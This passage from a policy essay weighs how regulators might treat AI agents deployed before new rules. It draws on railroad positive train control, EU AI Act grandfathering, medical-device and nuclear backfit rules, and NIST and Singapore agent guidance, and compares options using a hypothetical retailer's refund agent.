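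The regulations in force on June 11, 2026 did not include these changes, so railroads were still asking for permission case by case. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate* records two such requests from December 2025.

A regulator could adapt the proposal for agents almost directly. If the retailer's reviewing model fails, the rule might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 for 24 hours, and then none until the model works again. Customers with small claims would not have to wait, and the retailer would have a strong reason to fix the model quickly. The gateway would have to enforce the lower limit automatically, because a manager with a long queue of claims may be reluctant to impose it.

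People can also rely too much on an overlay that is working. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appear to have broken the rule requiring them to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see. The agency lists excessive reliance on PTC as a frequent cause of such collisions. In the mode used for these movements, PTC typically enforces only the upper speed limit and doesn't detect a parked train ahead. Five of the seven trains hit something at 20 miles per hour or less. The findings are preliminary, and some trains may have braked before impact, but treating a limit as a safe speed is clearly dangerous. Employees at the retailer could make the same mistake by assuming that any refund under $500 is fine.

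### Other answers to old systems

The European Union's AI Act exempts many existing systems, an approach lawyers call grandfathering. Article 111 covers high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. If a company put one into use before a cut-off date, the high-risk requirements apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so it would not need the exemption.

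The Act originally set the cut-off at August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal moved the cut-off for old systems along with the duties, so each postponement also exempts more systems. The Act's outright bans still apply to old systems, and the original text requires high-risk systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them.

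The exemption therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's introductory text equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An agent that predates the rules never had such an assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to check against. Letting a hiring agent reject applicants without human review would probably qualify, while fixing a security flaw probably would not. Replacing the agent's language model is a harder case, because the agent may make different mistakes even though its purpose is the same.

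This kind of exemption also discourages companies from updating old agents, because a company that improves its agent could lose the exemption. A regulator can reduce the problem by stating in advance that security fixes and tighter permissions never count as significant changes.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls a device "legacy" if it cannot reasonably be protected against current cybersecurity threats, whatever its age. In its 2023 guidance, the forum asks manufacturers to tell hospitals well ahead when support will end, so that hospitals can plan a replacement or take over responsibility for the risk. US law is less strict about devices already approved. Its cybersecurity requirements cover applications submitted to the FDA from March 29, 2023, and usually apply to an older device only when a change to it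 needs a new review.

The forum's definition of legacy suits agents better than one based on deployment date. Under it, an agent deployed last month is already legacy if it can work only through a shared login and its vendor won't change that, while an older agent with its own account and narrow permissions may not be.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 backfit rule generally allows it to require changes to an existing nuclear plant only if they would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The Commission does not weigh costs when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

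PTC would have had trouble passing the cost test. In 2009 the FRA estimated that it would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would bring $90 million a year in safety benefits. The FRA projected much larger business benefits, but those depended on the fuller system that railroads did not buy. A regulator using the nuclear rule would have had to reject PTC or declare it necessary for adequate protection. Regulators could face the same choice with agents, because companies can easily document the cost of a gateway but have few records of the harm it would prevent.

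The rail rules take a less familiar approach, accepting old evidence without exempting the old system. A railroad whose PTC system was fully working before March 16, 2010 could apply for faster certification and use an earlier approval and a record of service to support its safety case. It still had to show that the system performed the required functions, and to analyze anything that differed in significant detail from the approved version. The retailer could likewise get credit for a year of test results on its $500 rule, but not for reviewing email if it had never tested that.

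### What current guidance asks of agents

None of the main US guidance on agents yet works like the 80 percent test. NIST is writing "overlays" for AI, but it uses the word differently from railroad engineers, to mean tailored lists of security controls. To write one, NIST chooses controls from its general catalog, SP 800-53, adapts them to a type of system and fills in details, such as how quickly a company must revoke an access key.

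NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. As of October 20, 2026, both were still proposals. NIST had posted a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers tasks such as screening résumés. The project's new name follows a September 29 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI agent" in NIST's recent documents is an AI agent.

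NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as making decisions and acting toward complex goals with limited human supervision. The multi-agent overlay adds systems whose agents coordinate. A finished overlay would give auditors a common list of controls to check and save small companies from writing their own. But a company could install every control on the list without learning what share of harmful actions those controls stop.

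NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In October 2026, NIST issued incident practices with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

Regulators could adapt an incident-reporting duty from the railroads. A PTC supplier that learns of a safety-critical failure must promptly tell every railroad that uses the product, including those that have had no trouble. The notice must explain the failure and recommend what to do until it is repaired. If agent vendors had the same duty, the retailer could hear about another customer's loss in time to change its own settings.

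Singapore has gone further than most governments in writing guidance specifically for agents. In its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, it asks companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, make named people accountable, require human approval at important points, and test and monitor the agent. It also asks them to give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. Because the framework is voluntary, it needs no exemption for agents deployed before it, but it also can't be used to force companies to change those agents.

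### The options and what they cost

A regulator has five options for an agent that predates its rules. The table compares them for a hypothetical agent that causes $10,000 of losses a month without controls. In this example, an overlay takes three months to install and then cuts losses by 80 percent, rebuilding takes a year and cuts them by 95 percent, and tighter permissions halve them immediately. The loss figures exclude the cost of the measures.

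| Option | Who has chosen something similar | Main cost | Losses from the agent over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | The EU, for most older high-risk systems | People outside the company keep bearing the risk | $240,000 |
| Accept an overlay, with limited credit | The FRA, for non-vital PTC | Testing, and the risk that remains | $72,000 |
| Set a date for rebuilding | The EU's 2030 date for public authorities is close, though it requires compliance, not a rebuild | A new agent to build and test, and full risk until then | $126,000 |
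| Restrict its permissions | The FRA, when PTC fails; Singapore's framework | Slower service and more work for staff | $120,000 |
| Withdraw it | The FRA, for a train whose PTC won't start | The company loses the agent's benefits | $0 |

On these assumptions, an imperfect overlay delivered in three months does more good over two years than a much better agent delivered in twelve. This supports the FRA's answer to the unions. But the result would reverse over a long enough period, because after the first year the rebuilt agent loses $500 a month and the one with the overlay loses $2,000.

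The regulator can also combine the options. If the company restricts permissions on the first day, relaxes them after three months, once the overlay is working, and replaces the agent after a year, losses over two years come to $39,000. That is a little over half the loss with the overlay alone. But the company has to pay for both the overlay and the new agent, which may not be worthwhile if the agent can do little damage.

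Exemption makes sense for agents like the one that drafts the retailer's product descriptions, because staff can correct its mistakes before anyone is hurt. Withdrawal makes sense when a single action could cause severe and permanent harm that no fixed limit can rule out. Cutting harmful actions by 80 percent would offer little reassurance if the remaining 20 percent included the loss of a hospital's records. Most business agents probably fall between these cases, and restricted permissions are the best place to start with them, because a company can impose them without rebuilding anything or proving a catch rate.

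"Limited credit" for an overlay should mean that the regulator accepts it only for the harms the company has tested, and only until a stated date. The PTC rules also provide for an outside assessment when the FRA thinks one is necessary. The assessor must be independent of the supplier, but the railroad pays for the work. The FRA thought this would make railroads care about the quality of the assessment. The pollution audits in Gujarat give reason to doubt that, so a regulator of agents would do better to choose the assessor itself or repeat some of the tests.

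### Can companies rebuild agents faster than railroads?

Railroads took twelve years to install positive train control (PTC), at a cost of about $14 billion. An agent is software, and a company may change the agent's model or tools several times a year, so it seems reasonable to give agents much shorter exemptions.

The argument is right about hardware, but hardware was only part of the railroads' problem. By June 2018, working PTC equipment was on 93 percent of the freight locomotives that needed it, but the system was operating on only 66 percent of the required freight route miles. For passenger railroads, the figures were 73 percent of locomotives and 2 percent of the network. Much of the remaining work was testing, fixing software and making each railroad's system work with its neighbors'. At the end of 2019, GAO found that only 7 of the 31 railroads that had to make their systems work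 together had done so, and that problems with software and vendors were getting worse.

Companies that use agents also depend on vendors. The retailer can write new instructions in an afternoon, but if it bought the agent, the vendor has to make any deeper changes. If thousands of customers ask one vendor for the same change before the same deadline, they will all wait for one team. A regulator could address this by setting a deadline for the vendor as well as its customers.

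A rebuilt agent also has no track record, so the company has to repeat its tests. If the deadline doesn't leave time for them, the company may replace an agent whose weaknesses are known with an untested one.

Frequent changes also burden the regulator. A railroad must get the FRA's approval before changing a safety-critical part of its PTC system, and the FRA has 45 days to decide, though it can allow urgent changes sooner. If a vendor updated its agent every month, the next version would be ready before the regulator had ruled on the last one. The regulator would have to let companies make routine changes after rerunning agreed tests, and save its own reviews for new tools, wider permissions and new purposes.

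Short exemptions therefore make the most sense for work the company controls. The retailer could revoke unused keys and lower the refund limit within days. Listing its agents and putting the refund agent behind a gateway might take a few months. Rebuilding should have a later deadline to allow for testing. The regulator should extend that deadline only if the company has finished the earlier steps and publishes its failures in the meantime. Congress attached similar conditions to the last PTC extension, which was open only to railroads that had installed all the hardware and acquired the radio spectrum they needed.

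The cut-off date also matters more for software because it can be deployed so quickly. A company can launch dozens of agents between the day a regulator announces an exemption and the day it takes effect, whereas nobody could have built a railroad in a few months to get in ahead of the PTC rules. To prevent this, the regulator could exempt only agents already in use when it first proposed the rule, and ask for dated records, such as payment logs, as proof.
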